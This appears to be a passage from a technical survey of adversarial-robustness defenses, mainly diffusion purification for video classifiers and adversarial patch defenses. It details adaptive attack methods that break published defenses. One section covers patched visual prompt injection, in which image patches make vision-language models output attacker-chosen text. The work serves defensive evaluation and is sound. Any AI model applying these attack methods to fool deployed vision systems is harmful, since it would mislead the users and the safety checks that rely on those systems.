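The second half of DiffPure runs the diffusion model from t* back to 0 in small steps. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the picture, and the sampler removes part of it and adds a little fresh noise. The finished picture then goes to the unchanged classifier.

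The table shows how the formula changes an image at several values of t*. The numbers are in steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and they follow from a common noise schedule that Lee and Kim (2023) used in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*.

| t* | Picture multiplied by | Standard deviation of the noise | Perturbation of ±8 after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.97 | 31 | ±7.8 |
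| 0.1 | 0.95 | 41 | ±7.6 |
| 0.15 | 0.89 | 59 | ±7.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 99 | ±5.0 |

At t* = 0.1, the noise in each pixel value is about five times as large as the perturbation. This hides the change in any single value, but someone who knew the whole pattern could still find it in the noisy image. For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures, has 3,072 values. If the attacker moves every value by 8, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 420 after scaling, while the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of 41. The denoising network has learned ordinary pictures rather than this pattern, so it usually removes the pattern along with the noise. But enough of the perturbation remains to influence the network, and an attacker can exploit that.

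### Choosing t*

With too little noise, the perturbation survives, and with too much, the model redraws the picture as something else. Nie and colleagues prove one half of this trade-off by showing that the distributions of clean and attacked images become steadily more alike as t grows. For the other half, they derive a limit on how far the purified image x̂ can end up from the clean original x. With high probability,

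‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^(2γ(t*)) − 1) · C₁ + γ(t*) · C₂

where ε_a is the perturbation, γ(t*) is half the integral of β from 0 to t*, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on t*. The last two terms grow with t*, so more noise allows more drift. However, the limit is never smaller than the perturbation itself. It doesn't prove that purification brings the image any closer to the original than the attacked version was, and the evidence for that comes from experiments.

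In those experiments, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t* increased, while accuracy on attacked images first rose and then fell. Nie and colleagues chose t* = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 8/255, and 0.15 for ImageNet with 4/255. They attacked the classifier and the defense together with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. One CIFAR-10 classifier labeled 70.6% of attacked images and 89.0% of clean ones correctly. On ImageNet, three classifiers labeled 41% to 44% of attacked images correctly.

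Much of this robustness came from the fresh noise added during denoising. With a sampler that adds none, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 70.6% to 39.9%, although clean accuracy was slightly higher. Nie and colleagues regard the randomness as real protection, but it could only have made the attacker's gradient less accurate. Their test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Like JPEG compression, purification has limited use against observation-level attacks, because a setting that keeps the subject of a picture recognizable also keeps a plainly visible inset recognizable.

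### How VideoPure changes the method for clips

DiffPure can purify a video one frame at a time, but each frame then gets its own random noise, and the model may redraw the same object differently from one frame to the next. To avoid this, Jiang and colleagues built VideoPure on ModelScope, a video diffusion model that processes the frames of a clip together. ModelScope's encoder first shrinks each frame to an eighth of its height and width, with four values at each position. This reduces a clip of 4.8 million values to a compressed clip, z₀, of about 100,000. VideoPure adds and removes noise in z₀, and a decoder then restores full-size frames.

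VideoPure adds noise to a clip through DDIM inversion rather than at random. DDIM is a sampling method that removes the noise the network predicts and adds no fresh noise, so it can also run approximately in reverse. Inversion adds the predicted noise step by step, and denoising then recovers nearly the original clip. This preserves the content well but also keeps the adversarial perturbation. With DDIM inversion alone, a classifier labeled only 36.6% of videos correctly under a gray-box attack.

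VideoPure makes the return path miss its starting point slightly. In what Jiang and colleagues call temporal DDIM inversion, every frame receives the noise that the network predicted for the first frame, written here as ε₁:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · (z_{t−1} − √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε₁) / √ᾱ_{t−1} + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε₁

The symbol ᾱ_t has the same role as α(t) in DiffPure. The fraction is an estimate of the clean clip, and the rest of the formula mixes this estimate with slightly more noise than before. Denoising then uses the noise predicted for each frame, which no longer matches the noise that was added. The mismatch erases fine detail, including much of the perturbation, but leaves larger structures intact. This one change raised gray-box accuracy from 36.6% to 94.1%. VideoPure runs 6 of the sampler's 50 steps in each direction.

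At each denoising step, VideoPure also calculates the network's current estimate of the clean clip,

ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(z_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

where ε_θ is the predicted noise. It then takes a gradient step to reduce a weighted sum of two losses:

L_spa = −‖z₀ − ẑ₀‖₂

L_temp = Σᵢ ‖Warp(ẑ₀(i+1), O(i)) − ẑ₀(i)‖₁

Minimizing the spatial loss, L_spa, pushes the estimate away from the input. This loss doesn't distinguish the perturbation from real content, so it can also damage the content. The optical-flow loss, L_temp, is meant to limit that damage. O(i) is the estimated motion between frame i and the next frame, and Warp shifts the next frame back along that motion. L_temp is small when the shifted frame matches frame i, so minimizing it favors clips whose content moves consistently.

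The method uses these adjusted estimates only in the final vote, not in the next denoising step. When Jiang and colleagues fed them back into the denoising, clean accuracy fell from 96.0% to 79.2%. The estimates from the six steps, plus the final result, make seven versions of the clip. The classifier labels each one, and the most frequent label becomes the prediction.

The optical-flow loss made little difference. Under an ordinary gradient attack, leaving it out changed neither clean nor robust accuracy. Under an attack designed for video, including it raised gray-box accuracy from 51.4% to 55.4% but lowered adaptive accuracy from 82.2% to 80.2%. The test set had 101 videos, so these changes amount to four more videos classified correctly in the first case and two fewer in the second.

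### The VideoPure study

Jiang and colleagues tested their method on SlowFast and on a Non-local network, whose layers compare each position in a clip with all the others. They used 101 videos from UCF-101, one per class, and 100 from Kinetics-400, so one percentage point on either dataset is about one video.

The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly follows the gradient and trims the perturbation back to the permitted size, here 4/255. A second attack, TT, was designed for video and combines gradients from several rearrangements of the clip, so the perturbation depends less on exact timing. Both attacks took ten steps. The table gives the results for the Non-local network on UCF-101. The columns with BPDA, EOT or DiffAttack show results for adaptive attacks.

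| Defense | No attack | PGD | TT | PGD + BPDA | PGD + DiffAttack | TT + BPDA | EOT + BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.9% | 11.8% | – | – | – | – |
| JPEG | 99% | 8.9% | 13.9% | 9.9% | – | 16.8% | 9.9% |
| Wavelet denoising | 100% | 7.9% | 12.9% | 9.9% | – | 12.9% | 9.9% |
| Temporal Shuffle | 95% | 84.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% | – | 9.9% | 5.9% |
| DiffPure | 94% | 88.2% | 72.3% | 72.3% | 65.4% | 62.4% | 39.6% |
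| DiffPure with DDIM | 96% | 85.1% | 54.5% | 41.6% | 22.8% | 54.5% | 13.9% |
| DDIM inversion | 98% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 13.9% | 22.8% | 18.8% | 12.9% |
| VideoPure | 96% | 94.1% | 55.4% | 100% | 89.1% | 80.2% | 97.0% |

JPEG compression didn't help, even against an attacker who knew nothing about it. It did far better in the ImageNet tests by Das and colleagues, under a similar gray-box attack that could also change each pixel value by at most 4. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that video caused the drop, but one plausible reason is that the attacker can spread the perturbation over 32 frames, so the attack still works after compression weakens it in each frame.

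The Temporal Shuffle defense keeps 84.1% accuracy under PGD because the attack's perturbation depends partly on how it changes from one frame to the next, and shuffling the frames breaks that pattern. Many actions remain recognizable out of order, so clean accuracy stays at 95%. But TT's perturbation is designed for rearranged clips, and it reduced accuracy to 12.9% even though the attacker had no knowledge of the defense. The PGD result therefore reflects the limits of PGD more than general protection against gray-box attacks.

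Diffusion was the only approach that held up against both gray-box attacks. Across the two classifiers and two datasets, DiffPure averaged 82% and VideoPure 74% under PGD and TT without adaptation, with DiffPure doing better in seven of the eight comparisons. VideoPure's overall lead comes entirely from the adaptive attacks, where it averaged 86% and DiffPure 65%. Whether VideoPure is the stronger defense depends on how good those adaptive attacks were.

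### Purifying frame by frame

To keep the comparison fair, Jiang and colleagues ran every diffusion method in the table above on ModelScope, so "DiffPure" there processes the frames as a clip, unlike the original image defense. A smaller test uses image diffusion models to purify each frame separately. It evaluates the Non-local network on UCF-101 against PGD, with and without BPDA.

| Diffusion model | Type | No attack | Gray-box | Adaptive |
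|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | image, compressed | 49.5% | 30.7% | 22.8% |
| Guided Diffusion | image, full pixels | 86.1% | 80.2% | 31.7% |
| ModelScope | video, compressed | 94.1% | 88.2% | 72.3% |

Each row uses DiffPure's random sampling. Guided Diffusion does surprisingly well under the gray-box attack. Its accuracy is 8 points below ModelScope's both with and without the attack, and the attack lowers each model's accuracy by only 5.9 points. Frame-by-frame purification therefore removes the effect of this perturbation about as well as purification of the whole clip, but it preserves the video less well. This result is the clearest evidence that an image purifier can carry over to video against an attacker who doesn't expect it.

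The gap is much wider under the adaptive attack, 31.7% against 72.3%. Jiang and colleagues attribute ModelScope's advantage to what it has learned about motion and time. That may be right, but the models also differ in their training data, and Guided Diffusion works directly on pixels while ModelScope compresses the clip first. Stable Diffusion also compresses its input, and its poor results, even without an attack, show how much the choice of image model matters. The adaptive scores also depend on BPDA's approximate gradient, which may be less accurate for ModelScope than for Guided Diffusion.

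### How adaptive attacks get their gradients

BPDA, short for Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, is the substitution that the previous section described for JPEG. The attacker runs the real defense d on the input x, but calculates the gradient as if d had returned x unchanged. With f as the classifier and L as the loss that the attacker wants to increase,

∇ₓ L(f(d(x))) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u)), where u = d(x)

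Adaptive attacks work when the defense changes the picture only slightly. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple defenses on web-shop pages with noticeable perturbations. An attack that used BPDA for the compression step lowered accuracy with JPEG compression from 40.0% to 8.3%. For a defense that added Gaussian noise, averaging the gradient over random draws lowered accuracy from 39.6% to 12.1%.

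Diffusion purifiers are harder to approximate with BPDA. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how purifiers respond to small changes in clean images. JPEG and simple filters left the input nearly unchanged, whereas diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes, so BPDA's gradient did not match their behavior.

Randomness in a defense also hinders attacks, since a gradient from one run may be useless in the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many runs, 20 in the VideoPure study. With EOT added, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 39.6%, and the DDIM version's fell from 41.6% to 13.9%. VideoPure stayed at 97.0%, but it has no randomness to average out, so EOT couldn't have improved the attack much.

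Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that, even against random defenses, averaging gradients can give the attacker a poor direction because the gradients may conflict. They also object to testing each attacked image on a single random run, because an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs the defense to fail only once.

DiffAttack calculates the gradient through the purifier. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), AutoAttack works poorly against diffusion purifiers because gradients shrink or explode over the long chain of steps, the calculation needs too much memory, and the output is random. DiffAttack splits the chain into segments to save memory and adds a loss that makes the intermediate images deviate from their normal path. In the VideoPure study, the DDIM version of DiffPure had 22.8% accuracy under DiffAttack, compared with 41.6% under PGD with BPDA. DiffAttack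 also lowered VideoPure's accuracy more than PGD with BPDA did, on both classifiers and both datasets. On SlowFast with UCF-101, VideoPure's accuracy under DiffAttack was 63.4%, below DiffPure's 77.2%.

### Why VideoPure's 100% can't be right

An attacker who knows about a defense can always ignore that knowledge and run the gray-box attack, so a competent adaptive attack should leave accuracy no higher than the gray-box attack does. Yet adding BPDA raised VideoPure's accuracy in all eight comparisons between a gray-box attack and its BPDA version. For example, accuracy was 94.1% under PGD and 100% under PGD with BPDA. Among the adaptive attacks, only DiffAttack lowered accuracy, to 89.1% on the same videos.

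VideoPure's 100% accuracy under the adaptive attack is higher than its clean accuracy of 96%. On UCF-101, VideoPure makes the Non-local network misclassify about four of the 101 videos without any attack, and the adaptive attack corrected those errors.

VideoPure's adaptive accuracy shows the same warning sign as SECVID's score, because it doesn't fall when the attacker may change the pixels more. It stayed at 100% at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, while gray-box accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.1% and then 73.3%. In a separate test at 16/255, Jiang and colleagues prepared TT perturbations on one classifier and used them against the other, which required no knowledge of the target or the defense. VideoPure's average accuracy against these attacks was only 50.8%, compared with 48.7% for DiffPure and 32.3% for no defense. According to *Obfuscated Gradients*, an uninformed attack beating an informed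 one is another sign of failed gradients.

The tests of VideoPure's components show where this probably happens.

| Version of VideoPure | No attack | Gray-box | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal DDIM inversion only | 97.0% | 94.1% | 39.6% |
| With voting | 97.0% | 95.1% | 69.3% |
| With the two losses | 89.1% | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| With voting and the two losses | 96.0% | 94.1% | 100% |

Temporal DDIM inversion accounts for nearly all of the perturbation removal. Adding the losses without voting lowered gray-box accuracy but raised adaptive accuracy by 59 points. If the losses removed more of the perturbation, they should have helped in both tests. Instead, they seem to interfere with the attacker's gradient calculation. Jiang and colleagues partly intended this, since they describe making the chain of gradients more complex so that the attack gets stuck. This protects against attackers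 who use the approximation in the test, but not necessarily against those who calculate the gradient properly.

AutoAttack gives a lower and more believable score. Jiang and colleagues ran it, again with BPDA, on only 30 videos from UCF-101 because one of its components took 10.3 hours on a single video. Accuracy was 73.3% (22 videos) with VideoPure, 26.7% (8) with DiffPure and 3.3% (1) with Temporal Shuffle. With so few videos, the 95% confidence interval for VideoPure runs from about 56% to 86%. Its lead over DiffPure is too large to be due to chance, but both scores still depend on BPDA's gradient. AutoAttack may also be the wrong attack for a worst-case estimate. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.6% under AutoAttack, but only 46.8% under PGD with EOT and a better gradient.

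The published scores do give a firmer upper bound on accuracy, because a defense can't score higher against a fully informed attacker than its lowest score under any attack within the same limit.

| Classifier and dataset | VideoPure's lowest score | Attack | DiffPure's lowest score | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local, UCF-101 | 55.4% | TT, gray-box | 39.6% | EOT + BPDA |
| SlowFast, UCF-101 | 63.4% | PGD + DiffAttack | 52.5% | EOT + BPDA |
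| Non-local, Kinetics-400 | 61.0% | TT, gray-box | 54.0% | EOT + BPDA |
| SlowFast, Kinetics-400 | 66.0% | TT, gray-box | 44.0% | EOT + BPDA |

VideoPure still comes out ahead, and its accuracy of 55% to 66% is far better than the 4% to 12% that the classifiers achieve without a defense. But in three of the four cases, the attack that reduced VideoPure's accuracy most used no knowledge of the defense. Accuracy would probably be lower against an attacker who knew about VideoPure, and results from still images suggest that it could be much lower.

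### What happened when researchers corrected the gradients

Lee and Kim examined the original, image-based DiffPure. Nie and colleagues had calculated gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation instead of storing every denoising step, but its numerical errors weakened the attack. Lee and Kim calculated gradients directly through the purifier, or through a version with fewer denoising steps when memory ran out. They used 200 attack steps and averaged over 20 random runs. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 81.5% under BPDA, 74.4% with the adjoint method and 46.8% with direct gradients.

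In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found further errors in the code researchers had used for such tests, including slightly different time steps in the forward and backward calculations. They also argue that purification leaves the classifier open to attack, because the denoiser is itself a neural network and an attacker with an accurate gradient can steer it toward redrawing the picture as the wrong class. Under attack with corrected gradients, DiffPure classified only 17.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly in every one of ten random runs. Using the majority label of the ten runs raised this to 39.5%.

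Voting therefore provides some protection, but Kassis and colleagues also defeated it with smooth changes spread over wide areas, which denoising removes less easily than speckled ones. Even with voting, DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. This attack limits how much the picture changes by a perceptual measure rather than pixel by pixel, so it isn't a bounded perturbation in the sense used here. VideoPure's vote is also weaker in one respect than the one they tested, because its seven versions come from a single deterministic run and may all share the same error.

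*DiffBreak* is more directly relevant to VideoPure's losses. Some purifiers guide denoising with a gradient they calculate at each step. A proper attack on such a purifier must calculate how that gradient changes with the input, which standard software doesn't do by default. MimicDiffusion, which uses the input only as guidance, had a reported accuracy of 92.7%. When Kassis and colleagues included the missing calculation, they measured an accuracy of 2.7% in the worst of 128 runs and 25.8% by majority vote.

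*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) found the same error in tests of CLIPure, which adjusts its input by repeated gradient steps. Two versions of CLIPure had reported accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% under attack, but both fell to 0.0% when the attack included the full calculation.

| Purifier, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Earlier robust accuracy | After correction | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, by Lee and Kim | 81.5% | 46.8% | direct gradients instead of BPDA |
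| GDMP, a guided version, by Lee and Kim | 75.6% | 24.1% | direct gradients instead of BPDA |
| MimicDiffusion, by Kassis and colleagues | 92.7% | 2.7% | inner gradient included, worst of 128 runs |
| CLIPure, by Wesego and Rooshenas | 91.1% | 0.0% | inner gradient included |

VideoPure also takes a gradient step on its two losses during purification. BPDA skips the whole purifier, including this step. Jiang and colleagues don't report whether their version of DiffAttack differentiates through the step. If their DiffAttack doesn't, even the DiffAttack scores are too high.

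Randomness accounts for part of DiffPure's remaining robustness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an evaluation in which robust accuracy dropped to 16.8% when the randomness was held fixed. This isn't a realistic score for a deployed system, because an attacker normally can't control the defender's random numbers. But it indicates that the purifier usually fails to remove the perturbation and relies on the attacker not knowing which noise will come next. VideoPure lacks this protection because it always produces the same result for the same clip.

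Some diffusion purifiers may still be robust despite the re-evaluations. TARO adjusts an image toward a combination of the diffusion model's estimates at several noise levels. Its basic version kept 88.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack with approximate gradients, but 71.1% in a test on 128 images in which the attack differentiated through the entire process. A version with an additional network trained to recognize perturbations kept 87.5% in the stricter test. It also kept 90.1% under the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*, which reduced a version of DiffPure to zero. However, the additional network must be trained on examples of attacks, and one of the main attractions of purification is not needing them.

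All of these corrected tests use still images. Kassis and colleagues expect video purifiers to have the same weakness, because neither their proof nor their method of calculating gradients depends on the type of data. VideoPure has not been tested against an attack that differentiates through all six denoising steps, the two losses and the vote. Such a test would take a lot of compute, but it wouldn't need averaging over random runs.

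## Finding and removing adversarial patches

Compression, smoothing and purification rely on the perturbation being weak compared with the picture, but an adversarial patch can be as strong as the attacker likes. In the earlier JPEG example, rounding with a step of 50 erased stripes of ±2, whose coefficient was 16. Inside a patch, the attacker can use stripes of ±100, whose coefficient of 800 is exactly 16 steps, so rounding leaves them unchanged. But the whole attack is in one region, so a defense that finds that region can remove it and leave the rest of the frame alone.

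Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) compared both approaches on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs in *Local Gradients Smoothing*. They placed square noise patches near the border, where they rarely hide the main object. The table shows the classifier's accuracy by the share of the picture the patch covers.

| Defense | No attack | 2% patch | 3% patch | 4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
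| Bit-depth reduction, 3 bits | 72.8% | 13.4% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Total variation denoising | 70.2% | 14.5% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.0% | 45.0% | 33.7% | 22.0% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 70.6% | 63.9% | 62.2% | 59.8% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 71.1% | 70.9% | 69.8% | 69.4% |

All five defenses reduce accuracy on clean images by about the same amount, so stronger settings don't explain the differences under attack. The median filter does well partly because these patches stop working when their pixels shift slightly.

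### Local Gradient Smoothing

Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) assumes that the patch is the busiest part of the picture. It first measures how sharply the pixel values of the picture x change in the horizontal direction a and the vertical direction b:

‖∇x‖ = √[(∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²]

This gradient describes the picture itself, not the model's output. LGS then rescales it to run from 0 to 1 within each picture:

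g = (‖∇x‖ − min‖∇x‖) / (max‖∇x‖ − min‖∇x‖)

Next, LGS divides the map into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels. It keeps the values of g in blocks whose average exceeds 0.1 and sets the rest to zero, which gives a new map ḡ. The last step reduces the pixel values wherever ḡ is above zero:

T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λḡ)

Despite its name, local gradients smoothing (LGS) mainly darkens the suspicious region. It multiplies each pixel by 1 − λḡ, with λḡ limited to the range from 0 to 1. Naseer and colleagues mostly use λ = 2.3, so a pixel with the value 200 and ḡ = 0.3 becomes 200 × (1 − 0.69) = 62, and any pixel with ḡ above about 0.43 turns black.

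LGS also looked strong in an adaptive test. Patches covering 2% of the picture succeeded 18% of the time against LGS, compared with 73% against JPEG and 88% without a defense. But the attack used BPDA, which approximates the gradient poorly when a defense blackens the patch. Other researchers later defeated LGS on image classifiers with better-designed attacks.

*Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) found the same weakness in networks that estimate optical flow. It tested LGS and a related defense that fills the suspicious region with colors from its surroundings. An attacker who knows about either defense can make the patch smooth enough to stay below the threshold. Six of the seven networks were less robust with the defenses than without them. Both defenses also increased the error on unattacked driving scenes for all seven networks. For one of the most accurate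 networks, LGS raised the average error from 0.61 to 1.55 pixels. These results matter for classifiers that rely on optical flow, such as I3D.

### PAD: looking for a region that doesn't belong

Newer patches can look like ordinary pictures, so a search for noise may miss them. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for two other signs that someone has added a region to the picture. The first is semantic independence, meaning that the region's content is hard to predict from its surroundings. The second is spatial heterogeneity, meaning that the region differs in image quality because it came from another source.

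To measure independence, PAD slides a window across the picture and compares each window with its neighbors above, below, left and right. For two windows A and B, it calculates the mutual information

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

Here p(a) and p(b) are the frequencies of the pixel values in each window, and p(a, b) is the frequency of each pair of values. The result is zero if the values in the two windows are independent. PAD averages the results over each window's neighbors to build a map.

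A patch should have low mutual information with its surroundings, so it is unclear from the published formulas why PAD's later steps keep the highest values on the map. One possible explanation is that estimates from small windows are high wherever both windows contain many different pixel values, regardless of what the windows show. In that case, the map would partly measure texture, much as LGS does.

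To measure heterogeneity, PAD compresses the picture again as a JPEG and calculates how much each pixel changes, averaged over its c color channels:

D(x, y) = (1/c) · Σᵢ [f(x, y, i) − f_Q(x, y, i)]²

Here f is the received picture and f_Q is that picture recompressed at quality Q. A region changes least when Q is close to the quality it was last compressed at, so a patch with a different compression history stands out at some settings of Q.

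PAD combines the maps and removes the patch in four steps:

1. It rescales both maps to the same range and averages them.
2. It keeps the highest 20% of the values, then deletes isolated dots and fills small gaps.
3. The Segment Anything Model, a general network that outlines the regions of a picture, proposes exact masks. PAD accepts a mask if more than half of it overlaps the remaining area.
4. It fills the accepted masks with black.

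Jing and colleagues tested PAD on photographs of pedestrians, using object detectors, which draw boxes around objects. PAD needs no training on patches, and it beat LGS against nearly all of the patches they tried. One large noise patch reduced a detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, from 96% to 4%, and PAD restored it to 96%. PAD was less effective against natural-looking patches, raising average precision from 63% to 85% in one case but only from 36% to 42% in another.

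PAD was also tested on footage of people holding printed patches. The test used 1,100 frames selected from footage where the attacks tended to work, and treated each frame as a still image, so the results don't show how PAD's masks behave over time.

### Masks that cover innocent regions

PAD's threshold keeps a fifth of every picture as a possible patch, even when there is no patch. The later steps must then discard everything that isn't part of a patch. A follow-up study, *False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that these steps often fail, and that PAD and other defenses blacked out faces and shop windows.

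The study uses two measures of false positives:

- The pixel ratio is the share of all masked pixels that lie outside the real patches.
- The image ratio is the share of images with a noticeable false positive, where the wrongly masked area is more than 10% as large as the correctly masked area.

Patch recall is the share of patches that the defense covers at least halfway. The table shows the results for a flower-shaped patch.

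| Defense | How it finds a patch | Patch recall | False-positive pixel ratio | False-positive image ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | network trained on noise patches | 4.1% | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| Jedi | unusually high information density | 5.2% | 80.1% | 14.6% |
| PAD | independence and image quality | 55.2% | 61.5% | 87.5% |
| NutNet | network that can redraw only ordinary content | 85.4% | 63.6% | 99.7% |
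| SATED | multimodal language model | 84.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

SAC makes few mistakes mainly because it rarely marks anything. PAD and NutNet find many more patches, but more than 60% of what they mask isn't part of a patch. The usual detection scores barely reflect this damage. On clean images, PAD lowered one detector's score only from 97.1% to 97.0%, because the test counts people and masking a shop window doesn't affect the count. A video language model may be asked about the shop window, which it can't see if the defense has masked it.

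False positives do lower scores in a broader comparison of 11 defenses, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025). Averaged over 11 detectors, precision on clean images was 92.7% without a defense, 91.4% with PAD, 89.4% with NutNet and 86.6% with LGS. According to the paper's supplement, NutNet and LGS tend to mistake the background for a patch. The benchmark's version of LGS also fills suspicious regions completely instead of darkening them, which may lower its precision further.

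*False Positives Matter* proposes a defense called SATED. It prompts a multimodal language model to find regions that look added, then to reconsider any that fit the scene. A segmentation model outlines the remaining regions, and an image generator redraws them. SATED makes far fewer mistakes, but running three large models on every frame would take a lot of computation.

Even a low error rate per image can produce errors in most clips. Against a different patch, SATED had noticeable false positives in 4.9% of images. If errors were independent between frames, about 80% of 32-frame clips would contain at least one. The real figure would probably be lower because neighboring frames tend to share errors, but a shared error can hide the same object for the whole clip.

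### SmoothVLM: voting instead of searching

SmoothVLM defends against patches without searching for them. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed it for models that answer questions about still images. They studied patches that make such a model produce text the attacker chose, and noticed that these patches usually stop working if a small share of their pixels turns black.

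SmoothVLM makes N copies of the image and blackens a random 5% to 20% of the pixels in each. The model answers for each copy, and a second language model judges whether each answer shows that the attack succeeded. SmoothVLM then returns one of the answers that match the majority verdict.

If each copy defeats the attack with probability α, the probability that most of an odd number N of copies do so is

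P = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from (N + 1)/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With nine copies, α = 0.8 gives a 98% chance of success and α = 0.6 gives 73%. But α = 0.4 gives only 27%, so voting makes matters worse when masking usually fails. The formula guarantees protection only if α is high, and Sun and colleagues estimate that from experiments.

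Sun and colleagues tested SmoothVLM against 300 successful attacks each on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. It reduced the attacks' success rate to between 0% and 5%, and 67% to 95% of the answers recovered the content of the original image. Attacks that took the random masking into account rarely succeeded. Sun and colleagues argue that making a model produce a long text despite random masks is much harder than changing one label. That is plausible, but a better optimization method might still succeed. They also acknowledge that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to bounded perturbations spread over the whole image.

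The published procedure also has a practical gap, because its judge compares each answer with the text the attacker wanted, which a real defender wouldn't know. Sun and colleagues didn't test video, where ten copies of a 32-frame clip would mean processing 320 frames for each question.

### How patches behave over time

A patch that stays in every frame can influence the whole clip, but it also gives the defender repeated chances to find it. LGS and PAD process each frame separately, so they don't use these chances, and their masks can differ from one frame to the next even if the patch never changes.

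LGS can darken a patch in one frame and miss it in another. Suppose the average gradient in a patch is 30, the smallest gradient in the frame is 0 and the largest is 250. The patch scores 30/250 = 0.12, so LGS darkens it. If a bright caption then raises the largest gradient to 350, the same patch scores 0.086, which is below the threshold, and LGS leaves it unchanged. The patch would seem to flicker, which could confuse a classifier that relies on motion. None of the studies discussed here measured how well masks agree across frames.

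Captions and logos are also likely to cause false positives. LGS may darken subtitles because letters have sharp edges, and PAD may flag a channel logo because the logo has little to do with the scene behind it, which is one of PAD's criteria for a patch. Combining masks over time would make them more stable but may not remove these errors, since logos and captions also stay on screen across frames. PAD's quality test may also work less well on uploaded videos, because a platform that recompresses the whole frame partly evens out differences in quality.

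Other defenses look for changes between frames. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes ADAV, a defense for self-driving cars that compares a detector's output for the current frame with its output for an earlier one. If objects suddenly vanish, ADAV traces the change back to the pixels responsible. Because ADAV relies on this change, it could miss a patch that is there from the first frame. It also suits continuous footage better than frames sampled eight seconds apart, where an ordinary cut changes the output as sharply as a patch does.

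*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (2023) found that patches could fool a classifier when they appeared only in scattered frames. For one classifier, the patches covered an average of 0.7% of the clip's total area. A video language model that samples few frames may miss them, in which case the attack fails without any defense.

### Direct tests on video classifiers

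The most encouraging video result comes from *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), which trains a segmentation network to mark adversarial pixels and then replaces them with the dataset's average color. The tests used 202 videos from UCF-101, with patches that covered 5% or 10% of the picture and stayed in the same place. The attacks, which included AutoPGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size), took the defense into account.

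| Defense | No attack | PGD, 5% patch | PGD, 10% patch | AutoPGD, 5% patch | AutoPGD, 10% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 8.4% | 4.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| H.264 compression | 94.6% | 21.3% | 6.4% | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| PatchZero | 94.6% | 81.7% | 82.7% | 73.3% | 76.2% |
| Perfect mask | 94.6% | 91.6% | 93.1% | 91.6% | 93.1% |

The last row shows the accuracy if the defense knew exactly where the patch was. It is at most three points below normal, so the remaining difficulty is almost entirely in finding the patch. H.264 compression helps little, which fits the results for JPEG on still images.

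PatchZero's scores are limited evidence because the attacks took only 20 steps and the detector had trained on patches from the same kinds of attack. SAC also relies on a detector trained on noise patches, and it missed nearly all of the natural-looking patches in the tests above, so PatchZero might miss them too. Xu and colleagues report that PatchZero can miss a patch whose texture resembles the background, and that a few missed pixels at the edge can be enough to fool the classifier.

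LGS did much worse on video. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks* applied it to every frame for three classifiers, and the attacks still succeeded on 98% to 100% of the videos. On C3D, the average area the attacks needed to patch even fell with LGS, from 4.1% to 3.0% of the clip. The study attributes this to LGS damaging the original video, which makes the classifier easier to fool. The patches also contained footage from other videos instead of noise, and the attacker could keep trying patches against the defended classifier.

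*Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing* (2024) tested LGS, frame shuffling and PatchCleanser against attacks that include patches resembling things people normally add to videos. PatchCleanser covers different parts of the picture in turn and checks whether the label changes. The table shows the attacks' success rates on UCF-101, averaged over attacks meant to produce any wrong label and attacks meant to produce a specific one.

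| Patch | Classifier | No defense | LGS | PatchCleanser | Frame shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise square | C3D | 77.5% | 33.0% | 48.5% | 37.5% |
| Noise square | I3D | 70.5% | 32.0% | 36.5% | 41.0% |
| Viewer comments | C3D | 51.0% | 30.0% | 42.5% | 36.5% |
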